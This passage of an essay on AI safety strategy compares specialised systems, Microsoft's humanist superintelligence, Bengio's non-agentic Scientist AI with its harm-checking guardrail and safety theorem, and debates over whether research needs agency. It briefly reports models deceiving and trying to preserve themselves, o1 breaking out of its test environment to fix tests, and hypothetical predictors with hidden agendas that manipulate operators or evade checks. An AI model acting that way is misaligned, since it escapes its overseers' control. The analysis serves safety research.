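However, his claim that a STEM AI could do no alignment work may be too strong. Kumar and Garrabrant list several kinds of safety research that do not rely on human models, including safe ways to interrupt an agent, measures of an AI's side effects, formal specifications and containment. A STEM AI could plausibly work on the mathematics behind these. It might also help with interpretability if its developers let it study machine learning. But this would widen the loophole, since a system that understands neural networks well enough to explain them could probably design them too. How much machine learning to include is therefore a hard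 choice, and Hubinger's phrase "abstract science, engineering, and/or mathematics" does not settle it.

### The wider case for specialisation

A system can be specialised and still know about people. *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), by Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, instead proposes a large collection of AI services, each of which performs a bounded task with limited time and resources. Some of these services would develop new ones as people needed them. The collection as a whole could do anything a superintelligent agent could do, without containing any one system that pursued long-term goals across all its work.

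Drexler limits what each system does, whereas Hubinger's proposal limits what the system knows. For example, a STEM AI could never be a good translator, because translating well requires broad knowledge of human life. A translation system fits easily into Drexler's scheme, however, because its job ends when the translation is finished. Drexler's services could also do alignment work, such as testing another system for signs of deception, which answers Hubinger's main objection to STEM AI.

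The drawback is that AI research becomes central to the plan. Drexler expects progress to accelerate as services automate the separate tasks of AI development, with people directing the process and no agent rewriting itself. In the break-even model, that means a high b. The services also have to work together. If people rely on another AI to plan a long project, assign its parts and handle failures, the combined system may have much of the agency Drexler wanted to avoid.

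Hubinger discusses a design called narrow reward modelling and refers readers to Drexler on whether people really need general systems. Developers using this design would train an agent for one domain with human feedback, and train it to halt when a situation differed too much from its training. The agent would rely less on untested behaviour, but it would stop being useful whenever it halted. A research agent may meet unfamiliar situations more often than most, since discovery tends to involve them.

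El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine make a more practical argument in *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025). The paper argues that the usual objections to specialisation, which concern the harm to human workers of a lifetime spent on one narrow task, do not apply to algorithms. It draws arguments for specialisation from machine-learning robustness, computer security, social science and cultural evolution. It also argues for specification, which means stating precisely what a system should do. Engineers can test a program for reading X-rays against such a statement, but it is hard to write one for a system that people expect to do anything. The paper's argument does not depend on superintelligence, so it would still apply if fears about future agents proved exaggerated.

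In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith weighs the benefits and drawbacks of specialisation as a way to control an AI's capabilities. A specialised system has fewer skills it could use to gain power. It also meets a narrower range of situations, which makes it easier to test and oversee. But many valuable jobs combine skills from several fields, and a general system can adapt when the job changes. Training one broad model and adjusting it for each task may also be cheaper than building every specialised system separately. Carlsmith adds that a narrow system can still be dangerous if it specialises in something harmful, such as hacking.

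The drawbacks on Carlsmith's list mostly affect developers and their customers, while much of the safety benefit goes to everyone else. A company could agree with the whole case for specialisation and still make more money from general models.

### Microsoft's humanist superintelligence

Microsoft came closest among large developers to adopting the idea. In November 2025 the head of its AI division, Mustafa Suleyman, announced a team to build what he called humanist superintelligence. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) describes systems that would address particular problems, "tend towards the domain specific" and have real restrictions on their autonomy. Suleyman argued that a series of focused superintelligences would be easier to align and contain than one unbounded system. He wrote that nobody he had met had a reassuring answer to how an unbounded system could be kept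 safe.

Suleyman gave three examples of where the approach would matter. Two of them, clean energy and medicine, fit the description well. His medical example was MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that coordinates language models to diagnose patients. It reached 85% on case challenges from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, on which human doctors reach at most about 20%. Even this system, though, has to learn a lot about people. The third example was a cheap AI companion for everyone who wanted one, which would help people learn, act and be productive and would adapt to their lives. It would need broad abilities and a close knowledge of its user, so it is almost the opposite of a STEM AI.

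Microsoft promised focused systems just as it became free to build large general ones. Its agreement with OpenAI had until then barred it from pursuing its own AGI research and limited the size of the models it could train, according to Fortune (2025). Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) treated the new team as an attempt to catch up in the race to AGI. Suleyman rejected the idea of a race in his essay. He also acknowledged that less safe forms of superintelligence might develop faster, and that preventing this would take coordination between companies and governments.

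The team's first models, released about six months later, transcribed speech, generated voices and made images. VentureBeat described them as the start of Suleyman's pursuit of "AI self-sufficiency". They were specialised, but businesses wanted them for office work and media rather than research.

By June 2026 the description of humanist superintelligence had changed. At Microsoft's Build conference, Suleyman's division defined it as state-of-the-art AI designed to serve people and organisations, not replace them, according to the transcript in Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026). That definition doesn't limit domains or autonomy. The company announced seven models, including its first reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, which scored 97% on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition and 53% on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test. Microsoft also offered customers training environments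 for adapting its models into agents for their own tasks, and had already used this method to train a model for Excel. An Excel agent is specialised in its use, but it comes from a broader model, and the training is meant to make it better at acting.

A health model that Microsoft is developing with the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital system, comes closer to the original promise. The clinic is contributing its expertise and de-identified patient data, and will be the first to use the model. Microsoft AI's *Building a hill-climbing machine* says the model should be better at clinical reasoning than current general-purpose systems. The model is domain-specific and has an important scientific and medical purpose, but Microsoft is building it alongside general models rather than in place of them.

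In October Microsoft announced MAI-Base-2, a general-purpose base model with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 80 billion are active at a time. Suleyman told employees that it outperformed the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and took a quarter of the computing power to train, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：新基础模型超越OpenAI同类产品，算力仅为其四分之一* (2026). Seven more models followed in November. gen-ai.news' *Microsoft launches seven MAI models at Ignite 2026* (2026) names five of them, which cover coding, cybersecurity, images, real-time processing and decision-making. Microsoft has kept building specialised products, but it has not held back general models in favour of them.

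Microsoft's safety language has also moved towards rules for how models behave. In September it published a draft code of conduct whose overriding objective is that people keep meaningful control over AI (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*). The draft forbids models from evading human oversight, carrying out offensive cyber operations or helping with weapons of mass destruction. In an interview, Suleyman also called on AI companies to tell responsible third parties how capable their models are (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief*).

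Such rules can apply to a general agent as easily as to a specialised system, and they work only if training makes the model follow them. A STEM AI's safety would depend instead on what the model did not know. At publication, Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. The company planned to release a revised version towards the end of 2026 and use it to guide its models from 2027.

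## Building a predictor that does not act

Unlike a STEM AI, Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI could know about anything, including people. Its safety would come from having no goals. Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist and a pioneer of deep learning, launched the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to develop the system. He writes in *Introducing LawZero* that he did so because of evidence that leading models had begun to deceive, cheat and try to preserve themselves.

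Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that removing any one of the three factors behind agency should prevent most of the danger. Their design restricts two, the system's possible actions and its goals, in case one restriction fails. The system can only report probabilities, and nothing in its training should make it prefer one future to another. A chess-playing program has a goal in this sense because it favours winning over losing, unlike a program that only estimates who will win.

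### Averaging over theories

In the 2025 design, the world model writes its theories as statements about causes and effects. It keeps many theories at once and gives each a weight. The weight rises with how well the theory predicts the data, and it halves for every extra bit needed to write the theory down. The inference machine then averages over the theories to answer a question:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory)

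The sum runs over all the theories. Suppose a new compound damaged the livers of mice that received one batch of it but not of mice that received another. Either the compound is toxic or the batch that did the damage was contaminated. If the toxicity theory is two bits shorter, it starts with four times the weight.

| | Compound is toxic | Batch was contaminated |
|---|---|---|
| Weight before the data | 0.8 | 0.2 |
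| Probability of the observed results | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Product of the two | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Weight after the data | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Chance that a new, clean batch causes damage | 0.9 | 0.05 |

The averaged chance of damage from a clean batch is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.05, or 39%. A system that used only the more likely theory would have estimated 5%. If the laboratory cancelled any trial with more than a 10% chance of harm, it would cancel this one based on the averaged estimate but run it based on the 5% estimate. Much of the safety argument for averaging rests on cases like this, where a theory that predicts harm is probably wrong but still justifies some caution.

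Nobody can list every possible theory, so the inference machine would be a neural network that approximates the sum. It could train on synthetic examples generated by the world model. Bengio and colleagues compare this to Go, whose rules fit on a page although playing well takes a large network. A program with the rules can generate as many practice games as its computing power allows. They expect the network's answers to approach the correct average as computing power grows. They contrast this with current models, which have shown more deceptive behaviour with more training.

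The average can still leave out a theory that the world model never proposed. In the example, the missing theory might be that the compound is harmful only in combination with a certain feed. Bengio and colleagues liken the search for good theories to looking for mountains with only an altimeter. A searcher can make educated guesses but can't be sure of having found them all. Bengio and colleagues would give the system every theory that human scientists have published, so that it at least doesn't overlook those. When they wrote, researchers had tried these methods only on short theories in particular domains, using networks much smaller than the leading language models.

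### What the training leaves out

An ordinary language model first learns to predict human text and then learns to give answers that people approve of. The first stage may teach it to imitate human drives, such as self-preservation, along with human knowledge. The second stage rewards it for its effect on whoever judges its answers. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that this trains the model to choose outputs for their consequences, which leads to flattery and unintended goals. LawZero calls this implicit agency.

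*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes relabelling the training data to avoid imitation. If the Flat Earth Society writes that the Earth is accelerating upwards, the data would record only that the society made this claim in a certain year. The system would treat the claim itself as a hypothesis and estimate its probability. Only direct measurements, the outputs of computations and proven statements would be labelled as facts. Users would then ask whether something is true, and the system would have no reason to answer as a typical person would.

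Outside mathematics and the formal sciences, though, most of the data consists of claims. The system could learn a lot about what people say while "it is true that" came to mean little more than "people say that". The 2026 paper proposes that the system must consider the truth of each claim as one possible explanation for why somebody made it. For example, a single real property of a chemical would explain measurements, papers and warnings in several languages. This approach seems plausible where sources are fairly independent, but if thousands of authors copied the same mistake, the system might well conclude that the mistake was true. It would still be honest in the paper's sense, which covers calibrated answers given without strategy and allows for error.

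The other safeguard, consequence invariance, forbids training from favouring a predictor because of what its answers cause. Suppose engineers saved ten versions of a predictor, released them all and kept the one whose forecasts came true most often. They might keep a version whose forecasts came true because they changed people's behaviour. Under LawZero's rule, the engineers would have to choose using the original, fixed data. They could add what happened after release to the data for a later training run, as ordinary observations. The rule would also exclude rewarding whatever users like, a common way of improving commercial chatbots.

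The paper defines the property mathematically through symmetry. Training has to treat two predictors alike if they differ only by a reshuffling of future events that were equally likely beforehand. In one of the paper's examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast can shift the odds. A predictor could steer the number towards 10 by forecasting "up" whenever it was lower and "down" whenever it was higher. A symmetric predictor can't do this, because any pull towards 10 would have to be matched by an equal pull towards −10. It could still steer towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on which symmetries the real situation has.

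### Research without an agent

Bengio and colleagues describe research as a cycle in which data suggest theories, theories suggest experiments, and experiments produce more data. Scientist AI would propose theories and experiments, and people would run the experiments. It would favour experiments expected to reduce uncertainty about which theory is right.

In the mouse example, researchers would learn almost nothing by giving more animals the first batch if both theories predict damage equally strongly. They would learn much more by testing a clean batch. If it caused damage, the probability that the compound is toxic would rise from 40% to 92%. If it didn't, the probability of contamination would rise from 60% to 93%. On average, the test would remove about 0.6 of the 0.97 bits of uncertainty between the two theories. A second network would learn to estimate this gain from simulated results,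 so the system would not have to work through every possible outcome of every experiment.

Choosing experiments for the information they provide gives the system something like a goal again. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a system might tamper with the source of the information instead of learning about the world. They would exclude such tampering from the experiment's scope and have another copy of the system check each proposal for danger. They also suggest using a broad predictor to train narrow ones that know only the relevant science, and these may be enough for many projects.

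The same predictor could check the actions of AI agents. An instruction such as "do not harm patients" has several reasonable interpretations. The predictor would estimate the chance that an action violates at least one of them, and the system would block the action if that chance were too high. Bengio and colleagues say that the predictor must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, since a more capable agent might find a way around it. LawZero would therefore have to keep up with the leading AI companies for this use, even if it never sold an agent.

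### The safety case of July 2026

In the 2026 paper, the two parts have become an Explainer, which suggests statements that might account for the data, and a Predictor, which estimates how likely those statements are. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* describes this as a generator held accountable by a neutral estimator. Ordinary code, called the scaffold, selects the questions and controls which answers are released. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold has the Predictor estimate how much the release would raise the odds of a harm the designers have specified, such as the system copying itself to an outside server. If the increase is too large, the scaffold withholds the answer.

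The Predictor therefore estimates the harm of its own answers. If it consistently underestimated that harm, the check would let harmful answers through. The paper's main theorem concerns how likely training is to produce such a Predictor.

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if, even with the check in place, releasing its answers would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a chosen amount, compared with releasing nothing. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.) They sort all possible Predictors into bands according to their loss, which measures how far their answers are from the correct averages. At any step of training, they prove that

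P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training starts. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share within a band. For example, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

The proof is short. In every band the dangerous share is at most C × R, so the average over all the bands can't be higher. Whether the result is reassuring depends on whether C and R are small. The paper supports this with informal arguments and some mathematics that rests on further assumptions.

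The argument about R is that serious harm usually requires many mistakes that fit together. In the paper's example, a Predictor guards a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users, each over 100 critical turns of conversation. To allow this, the Predictor would have to misjudge all 10,000 turns. If 1% of Predictors made each mistake, independently, the share making all of them would be 10^−20,000.

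The paper presents that number as an illustration and says that its theorem does not assume independence. Independence would be a poor assumption for neural networks, whose mistakes often have a common cause. For example, a Predictor that underrated slow psychological harm would get most of the 10,000 turns wrong because of that one flaw. Similarly, the paper's appendix allows that dangerous Predictors could be much more common if the harmful errors lie in directions where Predictors can vary a lot without their loss changing.

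C should be small because training contains no signal that favours harm, so dangerous Predictors could become more common only by accident. Nobody can compute C or R directly. Researchers could show that R is too large by searching a narrow band and finding many dangerous Predictors there, but failing to find any would not show that R is small.

The argument also holds only if the correct averages would themselves be safe to release through the check. They might not be, because small increases in risk from many acceptable answers can add up. If 1,000 answers each raised the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01, and the increases accumulated, a one-in-a-million risk would become about 2%. The paper suggests sharing a total risk budget among the answers, but leaves the details to future work.

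LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announces the paper, says the case covers only hidden goals in the Predictor, not misuse, isolated honest mistakes or the safety of agents that people build on top of it. The paper also does not cover deliberately corrupted data or the behaviour of several Predictors together. It specifies what the relabelling of data must achieve but gives no algorithm for doing it.

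The paper proposes tests but reports no experiments. The tests include checking whether the system gives consistent answers when researchers paraphrase or translate a question, and whether it distinguishes "X is true" from "someone said X" in fields where it has seen few established facts. Until someone runs them on a capable system, researchers can use the theorem mainly to identify which quantities to worry about.

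### LawZero's resources

*The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reported that LawZero had about 40 staff in July 2026 and hoped to reach 100 within a year and eventually well over 300. The Digital Speaker put its initial funding at $30 million. The acknowledgements in the 2026 paper list the Gates Foundation, Schmidt Futures, Coefficient Giving and the Future of Life Institute, among others. Later in July, the chip company NVIDIA donated computing resources, which LawZero (2026) said would help it train and evaluate core components of Scientist AI at scale. LawZero was also seeking money from the Canadian government, partly to pay for computing power.

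For comparison, Patriquin gives OpenAI's valuation that March as $852 billion. LawZero can test its ideas without matching OpenAI's spending, but a predictor able to guard the best agents would probably be expensive. LawZero's first product will probably be a guardrail that customers attach to existing models, and its managers have discussed working with companies such as Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models.

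Fine-tuning an existing leading model would be the quickest way to build a predictor that does not act, but it would weaken the safety case. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues planned to make their short-term guardrail this way. Such a model has already learned by imitating people, and usually by pleasing them as well. The 2026 paper excludes this starting point from its guarantees, although it says that experiments on fine-tuned models could provide useful evidence. Customers could therefore use a LawZero guardrail for years before anyone builds the kind of predictor the theorem describes.

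### Microscope AI

Microscope AI, an older proposal from the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, restricts the system's actions even further. Hubinger's 2020 survey, which also covered STEM AI, describes how developers would train a model to predict data and people would then examine its internals to learn what it had discovered. They would use the knowledge themselves and never deploy the model. For example, if a model trained on medical scans had picked up an early sign of disease that doctors had missed, doctors could learn to look for it.

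Both proposals aim to let people benefit from an AI's understanding without letting it act. Microscope AI depends entirely on interpretability tools that can turn millions of numbers into ideas a person can follow. Scientist AI would have less need for such tools because it would state its theories in words from the start. But its users would rely on its answers, which can persuade or mislead people more easily than a model they only inspect.

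Inspecting the model still carries some risk. If it had developed goals, what it displayed could influence researchers, so they would need to check that it was not pursuing any. Microscope AI is also slow because people have to understand each discovery before anyone can use it. It could not screen an agent's actions as they happened, which is the service LawZero expects to sell first.

### Predictions that change the world

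Critics of question-answering AI have long pointed out that its answers affect what people do. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if the published forecast says 5%, but a 99% chance if the forecast says 99%, because the higher forecast would make depositors rush to withdraw their money. Both forecasts would be accurate. A forecaster scored on its results would do better with the second, because nearly certain outcomes are easier to predict. Its expected squared error would be about 0.01, compared with 0.05 for the first.

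LawZero's training rule removes that incentive, since nobody would score the Predictor on what happened after publication. But the rule doesn't determine which of the two accurate forecasts to publish. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues suggested asking what would happen if nobody saw the answer, and using another copy of the system to decide whether publishing it would be harmful. In the 2026 design, the Predictor works out the effect of each possible forecast, and the scaffold chooses among the accurate ones by written rules that people can audit. The scaffold could choose the forecast with the lower risk of harm, which here is 5%.

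This is a reasonable answer for a bank, where almost everyone prefers the same outcome. An election forecast could have the same structure, but there the rules would favour one side. People could see and dispute the rules, which is an improvement on a hidden preference, but the system would still influence the result.

A question with an impossible premise also has more than one acceptable answer, because the laws of probability don't determine what follows from an impossible event. A hidden goal could therefore influence which answer the system gives. Bengio and colleagues would have the system reject such questions, along with those whose premises are extremely unlikely.

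### Loops and hidden planners

A very short program could turn Scientist AI into an agent by running it in a loop. The program could keep a memory between questions, which the Predictor does not do itself. The 2026 paper accepts that a system built around the Predictor may be an agent even if the Predictor is not.

Bengio and colleagues reply that the goals of such a system would be in code that people can inspect, whereas an ordinary agent's goals are hidden in its network. The guardrail would also block dangerous actions. Both points hold when a careful operator runs the system, but someone who had stolen the Predictor or downloaded a public copy could write in any goal and delete the guardrail. LawZero's design therefore deals with accidental agency much better than with deliberate agency, and Bengio and colleagues say that laws and security would have to cover the rest.

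A deeper objection is that the difference between predicting and planning may fade as systems become more capable. A system has to work out good moves to predict a chess champion's next move, and it may have to plan as well as a company or an army to predict what they will do. Bengio and colleagues answer that a system can model an agent without being one, just as a psychologist can understand a criminal's plans without sharing them. They acknowledge that the distinction is less clear when people ask the system for a plan. Picking the plans most likely to succeed could resemble maximising a reward, with the same incentive to exploit gaps in the safety instructions.

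A planner could also develop inside the network without anyone asking for it. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues gave two reasons to think this unlikely. A theory with a hidden agenda takes longer to write down, and ten extra bits would divide its initial weight by 1,024. Scheming would also use computation that the network needs for accurate predictions. These are good reasons to expect the ideal average to give hidden agendas little weight, but weaker reasons to expect the same of the trained network, which only approximates that average.

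The 2026 paper tries to address the gap by making the Explainer state its reasoning. If an explanation did not support its conclusion, the stated probabilities would be inconsistent, and training would penalise this. But a network may contain knowledge that never appears in its explanations. Extracting it is a problem known as eliciting latent knowledge, which the paper says it has only partly solved. For knowledge that stays hidden, the paper relies on the theorem. A concealed planner would have to make many coordinated errors, and Predictors that do so should be rare. This argument again depends on R, which nobody has measured.

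### From predictor to agent

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues already wanted to use Scientist AI to find out whether a safe superintelligent agent could be built. They thought humanity might need such an agent to defend itself against a hostile system. By July 2026 LawZero described agentic extensions of the Predictor as a current research direction, and the 2026 paper lists safety cases for agents built on a trusted Predictor as future work.

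This is a more modest form of science-first ordering, in which developers build a trustworthy predictor first and then build agents from it. Compared with stopping at the predictor, this would give people who want agents something to wait for, and the eventual agents might be easier to inspect. Unlike a STEM AI, the predictor could also help with alignment research in the meantime.

It also couples the two stages tightly. Every improvement in the Predictor's knowledge or reasoning would also improve any agent built around it, and the extra code might take very little time to write. In the break-even model, the Predictor would raise both a and b, and the delay, d, would depend almost entirely on people choosing not to add the loop.

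Other companies already sell general agents, so LawZero can ensure that a predictor comes first only in its own systems and those of developers who adopt its method. Those developers would need a rule for when the second stage may begin. The 2026 theorem can't provide that rule, because it covers a single Predictor that answers questions, and an agent's safety would also depend on the scaffold.

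## Whether research can be done without agency

LawZero's plan assumes that a system that only answers questions can do much of the thinking in research while people do the rest. Critics doubt that the two can be separated, and they expect any system that is very good at research to be a general agent, whatever its designers intended. This objection combines two claims, that such a system would be an agent and that it would be general, and either could be true without the other. A laboratory robot that knows only chemistry might pursue one goal for months, and a predictor with broad knowledge might have no goals. If the claim about agency is right, a predictor that doesn't act would make a poor scientist however much it knew.

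### The steps of a research project

The steps of a research project call for very different amounts of agency. Suppose a team wants a battery that charges quickly in freezing weather. It picks a question, such as what slows the charging. It forms a hypothesis, perhaps that the liquid between the electrodes thickens in the cold, and designs an experiment with a thinner liquid. Then it builds and tests the cells, works out what the results mean and decides what to do next.

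| Step | What a predictor could supply | What needs a goal pursued over time |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Estimates of which questions will prove fruitful | Deciding which results are worth having |
| Forming a hypothesis | Possible explanations and their probabilities | Very little |
| Designing an experiment | Likely results of each design | Choosing between designs, though a fixed rule may do |
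| Running the experiment | Warnings about likely faults | Getting materials, fixing faults, finishing the job |
| Interpreting the result | Revised probabilities | Very little |
| Deciding what comes next | The likely value of each option | Keeping to an aim over many rounds, or changing it |

Forming hypotheses and interpreting results are mostly prediction, because the right answer depends on the evidence and not on what anyone wants to happen. Designing an experiment means comparing possible actions, but Scientist AI would compare them by estimating how much each would reveal.

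Running the experiment is the part of research that is hardest to do without a goal. Cells leak, suppliers send the wrong salt, and someone has to notice and keep working towards the result. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online material for Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that longer tasks take more initiative and that AIs become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. It cites OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to repair broken tests. But the AI that had the idea doesn't have to be the one that keeps the experiment going, and in most laboratories a technician does that. The predictor route depends on whether understanding and persistence can be in separate systems.

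Deciding what to do next is harder to hand over, because good researchers often change their aim halfway through. In August 2026 an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers. Claude failed, but in the attempt it raised the proven minimum share of zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. A system that only estimated whether a given proof would work might never have reached that result.

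People could choose the questions themselves, and for now they may have to. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for a human researcher. The Algorithmic Bridge reports that Noam Brown of OpenAI made a similar point about mathematics in 2026, saying that the company's Astra model was not building new branches of the subject.

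However, models' weakness at choosing research questions doesn't show that choosing them well requires agency. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, tested eleven leading models on research pitches in management, and the models barely beat chance. The researchers then trained language models on journals' past publication decisions, and these models showed judgement that both the leading models and human experts lacked. They learned it by predicting those decisions, without running any studies. But what journals publish is only a rough guide to what is worth knowing.

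The way people define success also affects how much agency a research system develops. A program can check whether a proof is valid without any information about the future. But the quality of a battery design depends on how the battery works once it is built, so a system that designs batteries has to model consequences. This modelling is still prediction, but if developers reward the system for how its designs turn out, or for how impressed the engineers are, they train it to choose its outputs for their effects. That kind of training is the most obvious way to get better batteries, but LawZero's consequence invariance rules it out.

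### Gwern's two arguments

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern expects agents to outperform systems without agency even at thinking. Gwern is responding to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who suggested in the early 2010s that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but doesn't drive the car. Karnofsky called such a system a tool. An agent would do the same calculation and then carry out the best action itself.

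Gwern's more familiar argument is that agents are better at acting, partly because they don't wait for people. If human review takes half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the pace. People may also stop improving the decisions. In "advanced chess", where human players use chess programs, strong players at first chose most of the moves. From about 2007, victories increasingly came from exploiting the humans' mistakes, some as simple as clicking on the wrong square.

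Requiring a person to approve each experiment slows research more when the experiments are short. If testing a battery cell takes 100 hours and a person needs one hour to approve the next test, removing that person speeds up the work by 1%. If the experiment is a ten-minute run on a computer, removing the same hour makes the work seven times as fast. The pressure to take people out of the loop is therefore greatest in computational fields. These include AI research, where a supporter of science-first ordering would most want people to stay.

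The other argument is that agency improves learning itself. Suppose a reaction stops working somewhere in a range of 1,000 degrees, and chemists want to find the temperature to within one degree. They need about 1,000 tests if they have to fix them all in advance, but only ten if they can choose each test after seeing the last result, because they can halve the range each time. Gwern gives many examples of the same effect in machine learning, from networks that pick their own training examples to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. AlphaGo reached professional level by predicting human moves and became superhuman by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that no human game contained.

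Gwern adds a short proof that agents can't be worse than tools. An agent can choose only to report its conclusions, so it can match any tool, and it can do better whenever acting helps. The proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. It doesn't show how much better the agent would be, and a developer who cared about safety might accept slightly worse performance. Gwern expects agents' advantage to grow as problems get harder, but acknowledges that agents are harder to build and can take far more computation to train.

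Much of the evidence for the learning argument is compatible with a fairly safe system. Gwern counts almost any choice a program makes as an action, including which part of an image to examine closely and how long to keep computing. The halving rule in the temperature example fits in a few lines of code and has no goals. AlphaGo was very skilled, but its only goal was to win at Go. These cases show that a research system should be able to choose what to look at next, but not that it needs goals about the world outside its experiments.

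Another reply is that most of a model's competence comes from prediction. Developers of the GPT-3.5 generation used nearly all their computing power to teach the model to predict text, and only a tiny share to turn it into a chatbot. On this view, agents and predictors will specialise rather than compete, which would suit LawZero well. Large predictors will do most of the reasoning, and agents will be built on top of them with little additional training.

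This reply is weaker than it was in 2023 because models now also learn science and coding through reinforcement learning, which rewards results. Training a model only to predict doesn't guarantee that it lacks agency either. Gwern thought the danger of planning inside a tool was mostly theoretical until GPT-3, which had only learned to predict text, turned out to be good at imitating agents.

### A planner that recommends an agent

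Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, describes in *Tools want to become agents* how a tool could lead people to turn it into an agent. Suppose people ask a planning system for the best way to reach a goal with the resources they have. The system is one of those resources, and perhaps the most capable, so the best plan for almost any goal may include letting the system carry it out. The smarter the system is, the better such a plan looks.

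This need not be explicit in the plan. For the battery project, the plan might schedule the tests so tightly that only the system could adjust them in time, or have the team return to the system for advice after every result. Armstrong's argument assumes only a search for good plans and people who follow the highest-scoring one, so it applies even if the system doesn't want anything.

One commenter objected that a tool stops once it has answered, giving the example that Google Maps doesn't send someone to Timbuktu when they ask for the way to Tunbridge Wells. Armstrong replied that an instruction to suggest a plan and stop restricts the system but not the plan, which can still include instructions for people to build an agent. He is right, but his argument applies only to systems that search through open-ended plans. It doesn't apply to a system that estimates how well a liquid conducts at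 −20°C, because that system doesn't produce a plan.

People could also reject the plan, but they might not. Another commenter asked how anyone would stop people from making a tool slightly more like an agent whenever that seemed like a good idea. This worry has held up better than the original argument. Anthropic's research already relies on many agents, and commercial advantage is enough to explain that even if no tool recommended it.

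### The dispute between Ngo and Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks agency is harder to separate from research than any of these replies suggest. In September 2021, he and Ngo argued about it at length in an online chat and in comments on Ngo's summary of his own views. Ngo expected AI to become strongly superhuman at understanding the world before it became strongly superhuman at seeking power, leaving a period in which people could use it for science, including alignment research.

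Ngo's main reason was that humans are a misleading example. Evolution shaped human brains to survive and compete with other people, and hardly at all to do science. An AI trained on mathematics or scientific questions might understand a great deal without much drive to act on it. Ngo thought that long-term memory and self-awareness were separate skills, which a system would probably lack unless its training rewarded them. GPT-3, for example, could do some reasoning but lost track of what it was doing in longer texts. Ngo also noted that systems much less general than people had expected had succeeded at chess, Go and protein folding. He thought the same would happen with theorem-proving, programming and many kinds of scientific research.

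Yudkowsky held that solving hard problems and gaining power draw on the same core ability, searching possible actions for ones that lead to a chosen result. People evolved to chip flint and outwit each other, and later used the same brains to build nuclear power stations. He compared a science-only AI to one that can drive red cars but not blue ones. Someone could build such an AI in principle, but the first one that training made good at driving could probably drive both.

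Ngo and Yudkowsky considered a system that plans only for hypothetical situations. Ngo thought it would differ from an agent because it would write plans without trying to bring anything about. Yudkowsky accepted that such a system might be somewhat safer if it could be built. But he pointed out that if its users described the real world to it as the hypothetical situation, its plans would become as dangerous as an agent's, even though nothing inside the system had changed. A single line of code could then carry them out. He thought the danger comes from finding a powerful plan, whoever executes it.

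Ngo granted that there is no sharp line between the helpful part of a plan and the part that manipulates the people carrying it out. He hoped that training could make a system spend 99% of its effort on the problem and only 1% on manipulating people. Yudkowsky replied that an AI able to design nanomachines would be lethal if it spent even 1% of its time on how to kill its operators. They therefore disagreed partly about how capable the AI would be. Ngo had in mind systems somewhat better than the best human researchers, and at that level a small tendency to manipulate might do only limited harm.

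They disagreed less about which kinds of research are safest. Yudkowsky considered theorem-proving the least dangerous, followed by analysing data that the AI had no part in producing, such as the records of a particle collider that people built and ran. He considered science in which the AI thinks up its own experiments more dangerous, because the AI then has to search for actions with particular effects on the world. This ranking follows the table of research steps fairly closely.

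Yudkowsky objected that the safer kinds of AI wouldn't be enough. He wanted an AI that could stop everyone else from building a dangerous one, and said that if a rock could save the world, he could build a very safe rock. Science-first ordering requires less of the AI because it relies on laws or agreements to restrain general agents. Its supporters could accept much of Yudkowsky's account of planning and still want AI theorem-provers and data analysts.

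One of Ngo's examples is now out of date. Models no longer become incoherent after a few pages, and the best can work on a research problem for days. This fits his view that such skills appear when training rewards them, because developers did train models for long tasks. But the gap he hoped to use depended on developers not training models in those skills.

### What the Riemann proof adds

In a comment on Ngo's summary, Yudkowsky wrote that he was "pretty fine with something proving the Riemann Hypothesis before the world ends", but not with an AI designing nanomachinery that factories built from proteins could make. He called these different orders of problem, and thought only solving the second could determine who controlled the future.

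The proof of the Riemann hypothesis arrived on 20 November 2026. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, guided the search, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

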